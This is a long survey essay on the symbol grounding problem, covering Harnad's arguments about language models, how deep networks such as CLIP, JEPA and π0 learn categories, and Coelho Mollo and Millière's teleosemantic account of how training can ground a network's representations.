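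Cangelosi and Harnad's *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* compares learning a category from direct experience with learning it from others' calls. Simulated foragers moved around a grid of mushrooms. They had to eat those with black spots, mark the location of those with dark stalks, and return later to those with both. Every forager learned to eat and mark by trial and error. Some then used the mushrooms' features to learn when to return, while others used the calls that foragers make when they eat and mark. Over ten runs, the best foragers in the second group returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, against 44.1 in the first group. When each group started as half the population and the fittest fifth reproduced, the foragers that learned from calls made up the whole population in fewer than ten generations.

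This is weaker evidence for the power of description than it looks, because the listeners received corrective feedback on returning, just as the others did. The listeners' input was three clean signals, while the others' was five features, three of them irrelevant. The simulation shows that ready-made categories are easier to learn from than raw features, which is part of what Harnad means by theft, but it does not show a forager learning from being told. Both papers describe their simulations as toys, and Cangelosi and Harnad add that only building larger models can settle whether such results scale up.

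### How many words must a learner ground directly?

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) looked for the smallest set of words a learner must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. They turned four English dictionaries into networks, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it helps define. A learner can learn any word whose definition contains only known words, then use that word to learn others.

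Circular definitions, which Harnad compares to a merry-go-round, are the only obstacle to learning the remaining words from a dictionary. If it defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader must learn one of the two some other way. A starting set of words is enough exactly when it contains at least one word from every such circle, however long. Finding the smallest such set is the minimum feedback vertex set problem, which no known method solves quickly for every network.

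The researchers first shrank each dictionary by repeatedly deleting every word that no remaining definition used. This left a "kernel" of about a tenth of the words. They then used an optimisation program to search the kernel for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be defined. For the two larger dictionaries, the program had found only a set close to the smallest after several days.

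| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest starting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (approximate) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (approximate) |

The smallest sets contain about 1.5 per cent of each dictionary's words, or slightly less. Harnad's usual figure of about a thousand words is rounded from the results for the larger dictionaries. No particular thousand words are essential, because each dictionary has a huge number of different smallest sets.

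The method makes learning from definitions look easier than it is. It keeps only the first meaning of each word, leaves out grammatical words such as "if" and "off", and ignores word order. If "apple" is defined as "round red fruit", a learner who knows those three words counts as knowing "apple", though the definition also fits a cherry. In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) tried to separate words' senses by translating definitions into graphs of their meaning, but they still used first meanings where there were several candidate definitions.

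The psychological evidence is mixed. Most of each kernel is a densely connected core, whose words people learn younger and use more often than the rest of the dictionary. The differences are modest, but they fit the idea that such words come first. However, core words, which make up at least half of every smallest set in the table, are no more concrete on average than words outside the kernel. One would expect them to be more concrete if people learn the starting words by sensing and handling things. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues claim only that a learner could get by with such a set "in principle", and think it almost certainly false that anyone learns a language this way. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with the language model GPT-4, agrees that adults write dictionaries for adults, and that children need far more direct grounding than the formal minimum.

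What survives these objections is the logical point. Some words must come from outside the dictionary, and they could be a small minority.

### Harnad's verdict on language models

Harnad uses this point against large language models. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he answers a correspondent who thinks language models are grounded indirectly through the people who wrote their text, much as blind people learn about colours from the sighted. Harnad replies that blind people can use such descriptions because their own experience already grounds enough of the words, as it did for Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. A language model, he argues, has no grounded words, so it lacks both direct and indirect grounding, though it can still explain a new word to a person, as a dictionary can. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, from late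 2025, he says that such models appear to understand by "cheating", since they have access to nearly everything that grounded people have written. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, arguing that training can give some language models the relation to the world that meaning requires.

The cheating is passing one test without the abilities that a harder one would require. Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if its side of a written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Harnad calls this test T2. The harder test, T3, also requires the machine to do everything a person can do in the world with the things its words refer to, and its words must fit its actions. Harnad now calls the motor side of the test critical, reversing his emphasis in 1990, because to categorise is to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, and naming is only one thing to do.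 His example in *Language Writ Large* is a castaway who has to learn which of an island's mushrooms are safe to eat. The castaway learns the category by eating or avoiding mushrooms and experiencing the consequences, and needs no word for it.

T3 also matters to Harnad because he thinks Searle's Chinese Room argument has no force against it. Searle could take the place of a T2 machine by carrying out its program by hand, but he could not become a robot that way, because seeing and moving are physical processes, not computations. Searle had considered robots in 1980, and answered that if some of his slips of paper came from a television camera, he would still be matching shapes. They disagree about whether the camera and motors belong to the system that understands. Deep networks have sharpened this disagreement, because in a robot that runs on one, Searle could in principle do by hand all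 the arithmetic between the camera and the motors. Harnad's reply then depends entirely on the camera and motors themselves.

Harnad is more open about robots. In the 2023 post he writes that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided that it learned to recognise and handle the referents of at least a minimal set of words and came close to human abilities overall. He does not require a human body, and admits that no one knows how many senses are needed. This fits poorly with his rule that grounding must always proceed from the bottom up, since such a robot might learn most of its language from text before it touched anything. The dictionary argument holds without that strict order, because a starting set of words lets a learner understand the others whether it meets their definitions before or after learning that set.

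### Why human scale?

Harnad's own theory does not obviously require the proviso about human scale. The network that learned "horse" from pictures had a causal link from horse-shaped images to a learned category, and from that category to a name, which it used to identify a zebra. If such links ground words, they ground a few words just as well as a whole language.

One reason for the proviso is that small successes mislead people. Harnad described programs that answer questions sensibly about a scene until one answer shows that they don't "know" a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He wrote that observers cannot resist reading understanding into toy performance and imagining the rest. Many mechanisms can produce a few correct answers, including tricks that fail on the next question, but a full range of human abilities would leave much less room for tricks.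 For the same reason, he insists in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025) that the test must be open-ended and not a ten-minute conversation. This argument gives observers good reason to withhold judgement about a limited robot, but no reason to conclude that its word "cup" is ungrounded.

The minimal set gives a different reason, since a learner with too few grounded words cannot get the rest from definitions. But that threshold is far lower than T3. A robot that could recognise and use the things that a thousand well-chosen words refer to would meet it, and might still be clumsy, ignorant and easy to tell from a person. In the 2025 text, Harnad says at one point that what matters is whether a system has learned enough categories directly to reach a minimal set, and elsewhere that T3 capacity is necessary. The lower standard follows more naturally from his account of how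 words become connected to the world, though the higher one suits his aim of explaining human minds, for which a partial imitation would never be enough.

Even a robot that passed T3 might not feel anything. Harnad treats feeling as a separate question from grounding. Philosophers call it the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why doing what people do should come with any experience at all. Grounding concerns what a system can do, so tests can provide evidence about it. Müller, by contrast, made conscious experience part of his "hard" version of the grounding problem. Harnad still holds that understanding a sentence has a felt side, which T3 cannot detect, and in the 2025 blog post he suggests that sentience may be a necessary component of cognition. If so, a robot could have fully grounded words and still not understand them as a person does.

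## The view that deep networks can learn those categories

Harnad thought that people might be born with detectors for some categories but must learn most of them, since evolution could hardly have prepared them for every category they would need. In 1990 he proposed neural networks only as "one natural candidate" for this learning. Optimists about deep learning hold that networks can now do it. They argue that, given enough photographs, video or robot recordings, a network with many layers finds the features that distinguish categories, without anyone having to know those features in advance. Networks do now sort photographs very accurately, so the optimists' case depends on how they do it and on what information their training makes them keep.

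### Abstraction in layers

In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner connects deep networks with an old problem about how people get general ideas from experience. John Locke held that all ideas come from experience, so he had to explain how someone who has met only particular triangles gets the general idea of a triangle. That idea has to cover triangles with equal and unequal sides, and George Berkeley objected that no one can picture a triangle that is neither. Buckner's answer is a process he calls transformational abstraction, and he uses the convolutional network as his model of it. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, credits this network design to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and it is still used in phone cameras and driver-assistance systems.

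A convolutional network multiplies a small patch of the image by a set of weights, called a filter, adds up the results, and repeats the same sum for every other patch. One filter might give a large total wherever dark meets light along a vertical line. The network changes negative totals to zero, and a step called pooling then keeps only the largest total from each group of neighbouring positions. If four neighbouring positions give 0, 9, 1 and 0, pooling passes on 9. If the horse in the picture moves slightly to the right, the totals might become 0, 0, 9 and 1, and pooling still passes on 9. The next layer receives the information that there is a vertical edge in that area, but not its exact position.

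Later filters combine edges into corners and curves, and those into larger parts. In Buckner's account, the layers turn examples of a category into formats that tolerate more and more "nuisance variation", such as changes of position or pose. They can do this even when two examples share no visible feature. Because a unit adds up its inputs, any one of several patterns may make the total positive, so a unit far up the network could respond both to a horse's head from the side and to its hindquarters from behind. Buckner believes brains can also go from a category back to an example, as when someone thinking about triangles in general pictures a particular one.

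According to the University of Houston (2018), Buckner concluded that these networks support empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. That support is qualified, because the designers of a convolutional network assume before any training that a filter useful in one part of an image will be useful everywhere, and that small shifts don't matter. But many newer vision networks do without sliding filters and pooling and still learn to tolerate such shifts, so with enough examples, training can replace much of what designers used to build in.

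Edmund Husserl raised a deeper difficulty for empiricists in the early twentieth century. Any two things are similar in some respect. A brown horse resembles a mule in shape and a leather sofa in colour, so anyone who groups horses by similarity must already attend to the right respect, which seems to require the idea of a horse. One answer from deep learning is that training reduces the loss, a measure of the network's errors at some task, and the network comes to rely on whichever similarities help to reduce it. So Buckner's layers explain how a network can discard variation, but not which variation it discards, since that depends on the task.

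### What four kinds of training keep

When a network processes a photograph of a blue cup near the edge of a table, with its handle to the left, the information its later layers retain about the scene depends on how the network was trained.

The oldest method uses labels. A person marks the picture "cup", the network assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list, and the loss is small when "cup" gets a high probability. Features that separate cups from the other things on the list lower the loss. The colour, the table's edge and the direction of the handle don't, so the network can drop them. Engineers often encourage this by training on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of each picture under the same label. But features of the photographs can lower the loss as well as features of the objects. If nearly every picture of a cow includes grass, grass will help the network as much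 as horns do. A label also gives the network no reason to record which cow it is, or whether it has seen the same one before. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought a child had not fully learned the word "apple" until it could tell one apple from another.

A second method replaces the fixed list with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One network turns each image into a vector and another turns each caption into a vector of the same length. The system then measures how closely each image's vector points in the same direction as each caption's, on a scale from −1 to 1. CLIP compared 32,768 images with their 32,768 captions at a time, and training raised the similarity of true pairs relative to all the others. For one image, the calculation is

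$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},\qquad L=-\ln p_{\text{own}}$$

where *s*ᵢ is the image's similarity to caption *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the system gives to that caption, and *L* is the loss. The number *τ*, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity count.

Suppose there are only three captions, the temperature is 0.1, and the cup photograph has a similarity of 0.4 to its own caption, "a blue cup on a table". Its similarity to "a red cup" is 0.3, and its similarity to "a boat at sea" is 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 gives 4, 3 and 1. Raising *e* to those powers gives about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 77.4. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 54.6/77.4, or 0.71, and the loss is 0.35. If training raises the first similarity from 0.4 to 0.8, the probability rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the original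 similarities would have given the right caption a probability of 0.38, slightly better than a random guess.

Training also pushes the image away from each wrong caption, with a force proportional to that caption's probability. Here the push away from "a red cup" (0.26) is about seven times as strong as the push away from "a boat at sea" (0.04). Harnad had said that the features a system needs depend on what it might confuse a thing with, and the same is true under this loss. If the other captions were all about boats, the image's vector would only need to record that there is a cup. With "a red cup" in the batch, it also has to record that this cup is blue. The network keeps what people mention in captions and can discard what they seldom mention, such as which way the handle points.

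The third method, which needs no words, hides part of a video and trains a network to predict it from the rest. LeCun, who now leads AMI Labs, argues in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that predicting the hidden pixels is a mistake. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but no one knows how to do this for every possible video frame. In *AI for the Real World* (Gamble), he gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A network trained to predict the pixels with the smallest squared error does best by averaging the possible outcomes, which produces a blurred image.

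LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *E* turns the visible part of the video, *x*, and the hidden part, *y*, into vectors, and a predictor *P* tries to get from one to the other:

$$L=\lVert P(E(x))-E(y)\rVert^2$$

The system measures its error between vectors, not images, so the encoder can reduce the error by leaving out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this with using the gas law to calculate pressure from temperature and volume without knowing the position of each molecule. The encoder could also reduce the error to zero by producing the same vector for every input, but the predictions would then be useless. He calls this collapse, and it is the main difficulty in training such systems. One common remedy is to compute *E*(*y*) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly.

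In the cup scene, training encourages such a network to keep the cup's position near the edge and the fact that its parts move together, since both help predict what happens if someone bumps the table. The network can discard the flicker of reflections. The loss has no term for cups, so the network will treat them as a category only if grouping them helps it predict. Predictable things aren't always important. The encoder may keep the pattern on a still wall because it is easy to predict, but a driver would care far more about whether a child at the kerb is going to run.

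The fourth method trains on actions. In the simplest version, a person steers a robot by remote control and the network learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images and instructions. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explains how its π0 model does this in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The company built it by adding a part that produces movements to a network that already handled images and text. Because movements are continuous quantities and not words from a list, the added part starts from random numbers and learns which way to shift them to reach a movement like the demonstrated one. The loss rewards the network for keeping the information that the demonstrator's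 movements depended on. The direction of the handle now matters, because the hand has to close around it, but the colour doesn't unless the instruction mentions it.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The network tries actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. The reward may come long after the action that earned it. In chess, as LeCun points out, a player has to finish the game before learning whether a move was good, so the algorithm uses the result to correct its estimates of earlier positions. Two situations that look entirely different can share one internal state if the same action is best in both and they offer the same prospect of reward. Of the four methods, this is the closest to how Harnad's castaway learns about mushrooms.

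Brooks's and Steels's robots lacked a single state they could use to name a cup, look for one and pick it up. A cup's name should stay the same however the cup is turned, but picking it up requires knowing exactly how it is turned. No single objective described here rewards a network for meeting both requirements. π0 gets further by combining objectives, training first on images and text and then on movements, and Levine reports that including web data in a robot's training helps it cope with new situations.

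### Why not learn from text alone?

People supply the labels and write the captions. LeCun and Levine both argue that machines should learn more of their categories from physical experience, though for different reasons.

LeCun thinks a system that acts needs what he calls a world model, which predicts the state of the world that would follow from its current state and an imagined action. The system could then search for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. He believes infants build such models partly by experiment. At about eight months, they systematically throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall, and they are then fascinated by a helium balloon that floats. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that understanding language "turns out to be easy", while understanding the real world does not (Nam 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). As evidence,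 he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. The robot learning researcher Deepak Pathak takes a similar position in TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn't LLMs*, arguing that a network could train on billions of descriptions of gravity without ever forming a concept of it.

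In the interview with Gamble, LeCun also estimates how much visual data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second, so the child's brain has received around 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. The comparison shows how much data vision provides, but it is weaker as an argument that vision is necessary. Successive images from the eye are nearly identical, so most of those bytes carry little new information. Levine says the same of robot recordings, which take up an enormous number of bytes but probably contain little information for their size. Blind children also learn language with hardly any visual data.

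In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Levine suggests that language models may build "a crude copy of human cognitive processes" from the text those processes produced, rather than learn about the world as people do. Their categories would then come from people, who had already decided what was worth describing. Video doesn't come with that selection, which Levine thinks is why learning from it has so far brought less than learning from text. He asks Patel to imagine pointing a camera out of a window at pedestrians, cars, water and clouds. A system learning from the footage could spend decades on the physics of the clouds before it got to the pedestrians.

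The two researchers therefore propose different filters. LeCun's system ignores what it cannot predict, whereas Levine expects a robot's purpose to determine what it perceives, because it needs to perceive only what bears on its job. He compares the alternative to spending a year watching every kind of sport and then learning that you have to play tennis. LeCun's filter would keep a slowly drifting cloud, which is easy to predict, but would drop the direction of a ball's bounce if the ball might go either way. Levine's would drop the cloud and keep the ball. This matters for grounding because the categories learned by a world model would follow regularities in how things behave, and these might not match the categories a robot learns from what it has to do.

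They also disagree about the place of language. LeCun thinks it will serve as an interface to a separate system that does the thinking. Levine builds his robots on top of language models for their general knowledge, and he does not see text as competing with experience. He is more suspicious of substitutes for a robot's own experience, and in *Sporks of AGI* he argues that simulations, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers should supplement real robot data but never replace it. As networks grow more capable, they get better at distinguishing substitute data from real data, so what they learn from one carries over less to the other.

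### Kinds and degrees of grounding

Even if these researchers are right, asking whether the resulting networks are grounded or not may be too simple. The philosopher Holger Lyre proposes that grounding has several dimensions. Functional grounding depends on the role a state plays within a system, causal grounding on its connection with things in the world, and social grounding on taking part in shared practices. A system may have one kind without the others, or have some of each only indirectly.

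Lyre's main case is DQN, a network that learned by reinforcement to play Atari games from the screen pixels. In Breakout, the player moves a racket to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN became better at this than people and learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks. In his view, the network has encountered only patterns of pixels, never a racket or a ball. But it may well have formed stable internal states for the patterns that people call the ball and the racket, and linked those states to how the patterns behave. He regards this as functional grounding, and as all that matters for playing the game.

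In chess, a piece is a knight because of how the rules let it move, so swapping the names "knight" and "bishop" throughout a chess program would introduce no errors. SHRDLU's colour words are different, because they are supposed to stand for something outside the program. Lyre therefore doesn't offer functional grounding as a replacement for reference. He thinks translation programs have a little more grounding, because they learned from texts written by people who dealt with the world, which connects the programs indirectly to things and to social practices.

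Lyre agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the symbol grounding problem chiefly concerns reference. His scheme is still useful for deep networks, because it lets us say that π0 has a direct causal connection to cups that a translation program lacks, without deciding whether either understands the word. But his verdict on DQN seems too harsh. The ball in Breakout is a pattern on a screen, for human players as much as for the network. DQN detects that pattern and changes where it goes, so it has causal contact with the ball, although it lacks a human player's knowledge of other balls.

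### Who chose the categories?

Critics object that the categories in these networks belong to the people who trained them. Taddeo and Floridi made this complaint about Harnad's small networks, and it now applies on a much larger scale. OpenAI collected CLIP's images by searching for half a million terms, most of them from English Wikipedia, so human categories shaped the collection before training began. A robot trained by remote control learns to sort situations as its operators did. One reader of *Sporks of AGI* extended the point to every kind of robot data, including demonstrations on the robot itself, and concluded that "There is no escaping the inductive biases of humans". An inductive bias is an assumption that steers what a system learns from its examples.

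The optimists can accept most of this but deny that it matters. Evolution determined the structure of the human eye, the range of colours it sees, and what hurts and what tastes sweet, yet no one concludes that a child's categories are not the child's own. Choosing examples is also different from writing a definition. Shakey's programmers had to specify what counts as a pyramid, but CLIP's engineers could not have written down the features by which it recognises a cup.

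This reply works better for some kinds of training than for others, even under the weaker version of Taddeo and Floridi's condition, which forbids only ready-made categories and word meanings. Labels break this condition outright, and captions break it less neatly, since they bring in words that already have meanings. Copying people's movements brings in their way of sorting situations, though not their words. Reinforcement learning is acceptable only if the reward doesn't already contain the category. If a program rewards a robot each time the program's own cup detector registers a cup, it already contains the category "cup". Predicting video breaks the condition least, because the designers choose the footage and the loss, but neither contains a list of things to be found. If such a network forms a state for cups, and someone then teaches it the word, that person supplies only the name,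 as parents do.

Optimists can also point to agreement between different networks. Quanta Magazine describes a hypothesis from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that very different AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data. If so, the categories depend more on the world than on any one team's choices. But the agreement could also come from similarities in the data, because people took nearly all the photographs and chose subjects that interested them. A robot that decides for itself where to look would depend less on those choices, which gives optimists their own reason to want networks that act.

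## The view that what counts is what training selects for

Optimists about deep learning want a network's categories to come more from the world than from the people who trained it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask a more basic question: if a network contains a state that appears whenever a cup is in view, what makes that state about cups, and not just a pattern of numbers that accompanies them? They argue that it depends on why training kept the state. They first made the argument in a 2023 preprint, revised it in 2025 and published the final version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

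### Why information is not enough

Their argument rests on teleosemantics, the theory that a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. The philosophers Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander developed it mainly with animals in mind, and vision provides a simple example. In the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, certain neurons fire when there is an edge in view, such as the line where a dark table meets a pale wall. A chain of causes runs from the edge to the neuron, so the firing carries information about the edge. In terms of probability,

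$$P(\text{edge}\mid\text{firing})>P(\text{edge})$$

Smoke carries information about fire in the same way, but smoke doesn't represent fire. A person who sees the smoke may conclude that something is burning, and the representation is then in the person.

A signal also could never be false if its meaning were just the information it carries. Suppose a surgeon's electrode makes the neuron fire in complete darkness. This seems to be a false signal of an edge. But if the firing meant whatever it makes most probable, it would mean "edge or electrode", because the probability that at least one of two things is present is never lower than the probability of either one. The signal would then be true in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after an argument by Jerry Fodor, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as something any theory of representation has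 to deal with.

Teleosemantics explains this error by the neuron's evolutionary history. Neurons of this kind spread because their firing correlated with edges, and detecting edges helped animals see. Their response to electrodes played no part in why they spread. Detecting edges is therefore the neuron's function, just as pumping blood is the heart's function although hearts also make a noise. When an electrode makes the neuron fire, the neuron misrepresents an edge as present, whether or not anyone interprets the firing.

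A signal can mean something even if it is wrong most of the time. A hare might bolt at twenty rustles in the grass when a fox made only one of them. If a fox is nearby one moment in a thousand, it is fifty times as likely to be nearby when the hare bolts. The alarm means "fox" because occasional true alarms kept the hare's ancestors alive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for referential grounding from this theory:

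1. **Information:** the state carries information about something in the world, through a chain of causes that may be long and indirect.
2. **Selection:** evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to succeed.

Harnad's link from the word "horse" to a learned visual category does not meet these conditions by itself, since the category is one more internal state. Nor is it enough for visual states to resemble what they are about, as Harnad's icons do. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that matches between one pattern of relations and another are everywhere. A match matters only if the system exploits it and succeeds because of it.

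### Recordings of whole lives

The 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper includes a thought experiment about a network trained on vast amounts of sensor data. Far-future scientists invent a brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears and feels and every movement they make, including speech and writing. Millions of people wear one from birth. Engineers then train a network, the S-model, on the recordings, which it processes in pieces of perhaps five seconds. One part of the network compresses the recording so far into a vector, and another part uses the vector to predict the next piece. Training adjusts the network to reduce its prediction errors. Given a few seconds of a recording, the trained S-model could continue it with sights, sounds and movements that no one could distinguish from real ones.

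The S-model would have a great deal of sensorimotor grounding, since its states for a word such as "football" would be linked to sights, sounds and movements. But like a language model, it is trained to predict the next item in a sequence that people produced. It learns from their contact with the world and has none of its own, so even rich links among its states leave open what those states are about.

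Despite the thought experiment, sensor data are still useful because they help a network meet the information condition. Signals from the eyes and ears closely follow the structure of the things that cause them, while a writer passes on only what words can express and what seems worth mentioning. The recordings would therefore hold far more information about the world than any collection of text. The 2023 paper treats this as a difference of degree and places language models, models trained on pictures with captions, and the S-model on one continuous scale. Whether a network also meets the selection condition depends on what its training rewards, and the S-model's training rewards only a match with the recording.

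### Where a language model gets its functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can meet both conditions even though it has no sensor data. People write about fires partly because they have seen fires, so text carries information about fire, just as a history book carries information about an ancient city. The selection condition is harder to meet, because a model's basic training, called pre-training, rewards it for correctly predicting the next word. Many people wrongly believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, and when a training text contains that mistake, the model does better by repeating it. Pre-training therefore does not select against false statements as such.

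The main argument therefore concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt by written standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Engineers train a second network to predict these rankings and use its predictions as the reward for the language model. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" gets a higher reward than "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital, not because of how often people write either word. States that help the model answer truthfully persist because they carry the right information. If the model later answers "Sydney", it fails at something training selected it to do, so it misrepresents.

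They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. A network can learn to continue written records of a board game. To be right, its guesses must be legal moves, and which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are. Researchers have found that such networks encode the position on the board in internal states that affect the moves they produce. The networks are trained only to predict the next symbol, but tracking the board is a good way to do this, so training selects for states that track the board.

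### CLIP, SayCan and robots that learn from acting

CLIP, which learned to match photographs with their captions, easily meets the information condition. Light from a real cup shaped the photograph, and the person who wrote the caption usually knew what the photograph showed. But CLIP's training counts a match as correct whenever the picture and the caption came as a pair. If someone captioned a photograph of a cup "a boat at sea", training would reduce the loss by moving the photograph's representation closer to those of boats. The 2023 paper concluded that CLIP lacks referential grounding, although people commonly call such models grounded by definition. It also concluded that a fine-tuned chatbot that had never processed a picture was a better candidate.

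This verdict is hard to reconcile with the argument about board games. Most captions fit their pictures, so tracking cups is a good way to match captions, just as tracking the pieces is a good way to predict moves. If predicting moves gives a network the function of tracking the board, matching captions should give CLIP the function of tracking cups. Predicting the next five seconds of a football match should likewise give the S-model the function of tracking the ball. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the argument most plausible where formal rules determine which continuations are right. Captions and recordings are messier than game records, but the selection is of the same kind, only less precise. In their 2026 commentary on the paper, written for the Brains Blog, they no longer pass judgment on CLIP by name. They say only that a model that takes in pixels needs "the right learning history"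 to represent more than patterns of pixels.

SayCan, a robot system from 2022, has a body but fails for a different reason. A language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, like finding an apple and picking it up, and separate software for vision and movement carries them out. The language model is "frozen", meaning its weights stay fixed while the robot works, so it would not change even if the arm dropped every apple. Its states may be about apples because of its earlier training, but the robot contributes nothing to this.

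The engineers gave SayCan's language model a prompt with worked examples, and the 2023 paper accepts that a model can briefly acquire a new function by learning from examples in a prompt. But these examples teach it to set goals. Unlike the statement "there is an apple on the table", the goal "pick up the apple" is neither true nor false, and it succeeds if the world changes to fit it. Coelho Mollo and Millière thought that satisfying goals might support a different and more complicated kind of right and wrong, which they left for later work.

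An agent in a simulated three-dimensional room passes the test that SayCan fails. It explores the room, and whenever it looks steadily at an unfamiliar object, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". The objects then change places, and the agent receives an instruction to pick up a dax. Training rewards it for picking up the right object. The agent would get less reward if its state for the word "dax" did not distinguish daxes from other things, so that state has the function of tracking daxes, at least within the simulation.

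These cases explain why Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that language models can be grounded without a body or several kinds of input. SayCan's language model is attached to a robot body but learns nothing from it, so having a body is not sufficient for grounding. It is not necessary either, if fine-tuning on true answers gives a chatbot's states the function of tracking facts. A robot's body can still matter a great deal when the results of its movements determine which states training selects.

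Coelho Mollo and Millière see this happening in vision-language-action models, and the 2026 commentary names Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These networks train on images, language, recorded movements, task descriptions and signals about the positions of the robot's joints. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, at least some of the networks' internal states survive because they help the system choose actions "that make the world come out a ...". A state for the direction of a cup's handle is a good candidate. The handle affects the state through the camera while the robot is working, and a wrong state sends the hand to the wrong place.

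How well such a model meets the selection condition depends on its training. When a network learns by copying a person who steers the robot, reproducing a clumsy demonstration that knocks the cup over counts as correct. Success affects the training only because people mostly record successful attempts. When the robot learns by practising instead, training that rewards it for lifting cups selects for success directly. The commentary's phrase about coupling "perception, action, and success" fits this kind of practice better than copying.

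The commentary also raises two questions that the 2023 paper barely discussed. The first is what the states of such a system represent. A robot's training might favour a state that groups cups with jugs and buckets because the same grip works on all of them. People have no ordinary word for what that state would represent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of AI systems may be partly or wholly "alien". The second question is which part of a system has the content. Their conclusion about SayCan applies only to its language model, but many systems now combine a language model with memory, tools and other networks, and the whole system may represent things that no single component does.

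### Does history matter?

Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks and talks as the person would. But classical teleosemantics has the odd consequence that he represents nothing, because neither evolution nor learning selected any of his states. When he jumps out of the way of a bus, no state of his brain is about the bus. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose version of the theory counts learning as well as evolution, concedes that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled content.

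Other theories avoid the problem. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes theories that look to a system's evolutionary or learning environment from informational theories, which rely more on correlations in its present environment. Under another principle, a state represents a bus roughly when it drives behaviour directed at buses. Researchers can test this in a network by altering the state and observing the output. By either of these standards, Swampman would represent the bus from his first minute, and so would a network that got its weights by pure luck.

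The Swampman example is uncomfortable for Coelho Mollo and Millière but does not refute their view. No one will meet a Swampman, and copying a trained network does not create one, since the copy exists only because the original worked. Engineers also know a network's training history far better than anyone knows an animal's past. But the example does show that, on their view, two machines could behave identically in every situation while only one had states about the world. Anyone who hoped, as Harnad did, that grounding would explain what a machine can do next has reason to look for grounding in how the machine works now, and to treat its history as evidence of how it works.

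*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different doubt about teleosemantics. The theory explains why a state has its content, but only within a system that already uses its states to guide what it does. It does not explain how such a system arises. This gap is less serious for deep networks, because engineers build each layer to use the output of the layer before. We still need to explain what the states come to represent.

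The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raises a more practical objection, arguing that fine-tuning changes a model too little to determine what its states are about. Pre-training largely forms those states, and fine-tuning adjusts them slightly. If a state connected with Canberra already existed when fine-tuning began, it seems strange that a small adjustment should make it about Canberra.

The size of the change is the weaker part of this objection, because selection can preserve a trait as well as produce it. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm and later stayed because they helped birds fly. Flight is now one of their functions, even if the feathers changed little. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise describe states that "persist through this further training" because they carry useful information. Fine-tuning also adds a standard that pre-training lacks, since it penalises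 the popular mistake about Sydney that pre-training rewarded.

But the objection does limit how much fine-tuning can explain, because people can rank answers to only a small share of the questions a model might face. A state that helps with questions about capital cities may persist because it leads to true answers, but a state connected with an obscure river that no one asked about is more likely to persist because nothing disturbed it. Fine-tuning might give that state a function indirectly by strengthening a general mechanism for retrieving facts, but this would have to be shown for that mechanism. The argument from fine-tuning therefore supports grounding for part of what a chatbot can talk about, and pre-training would have to account for the rest.

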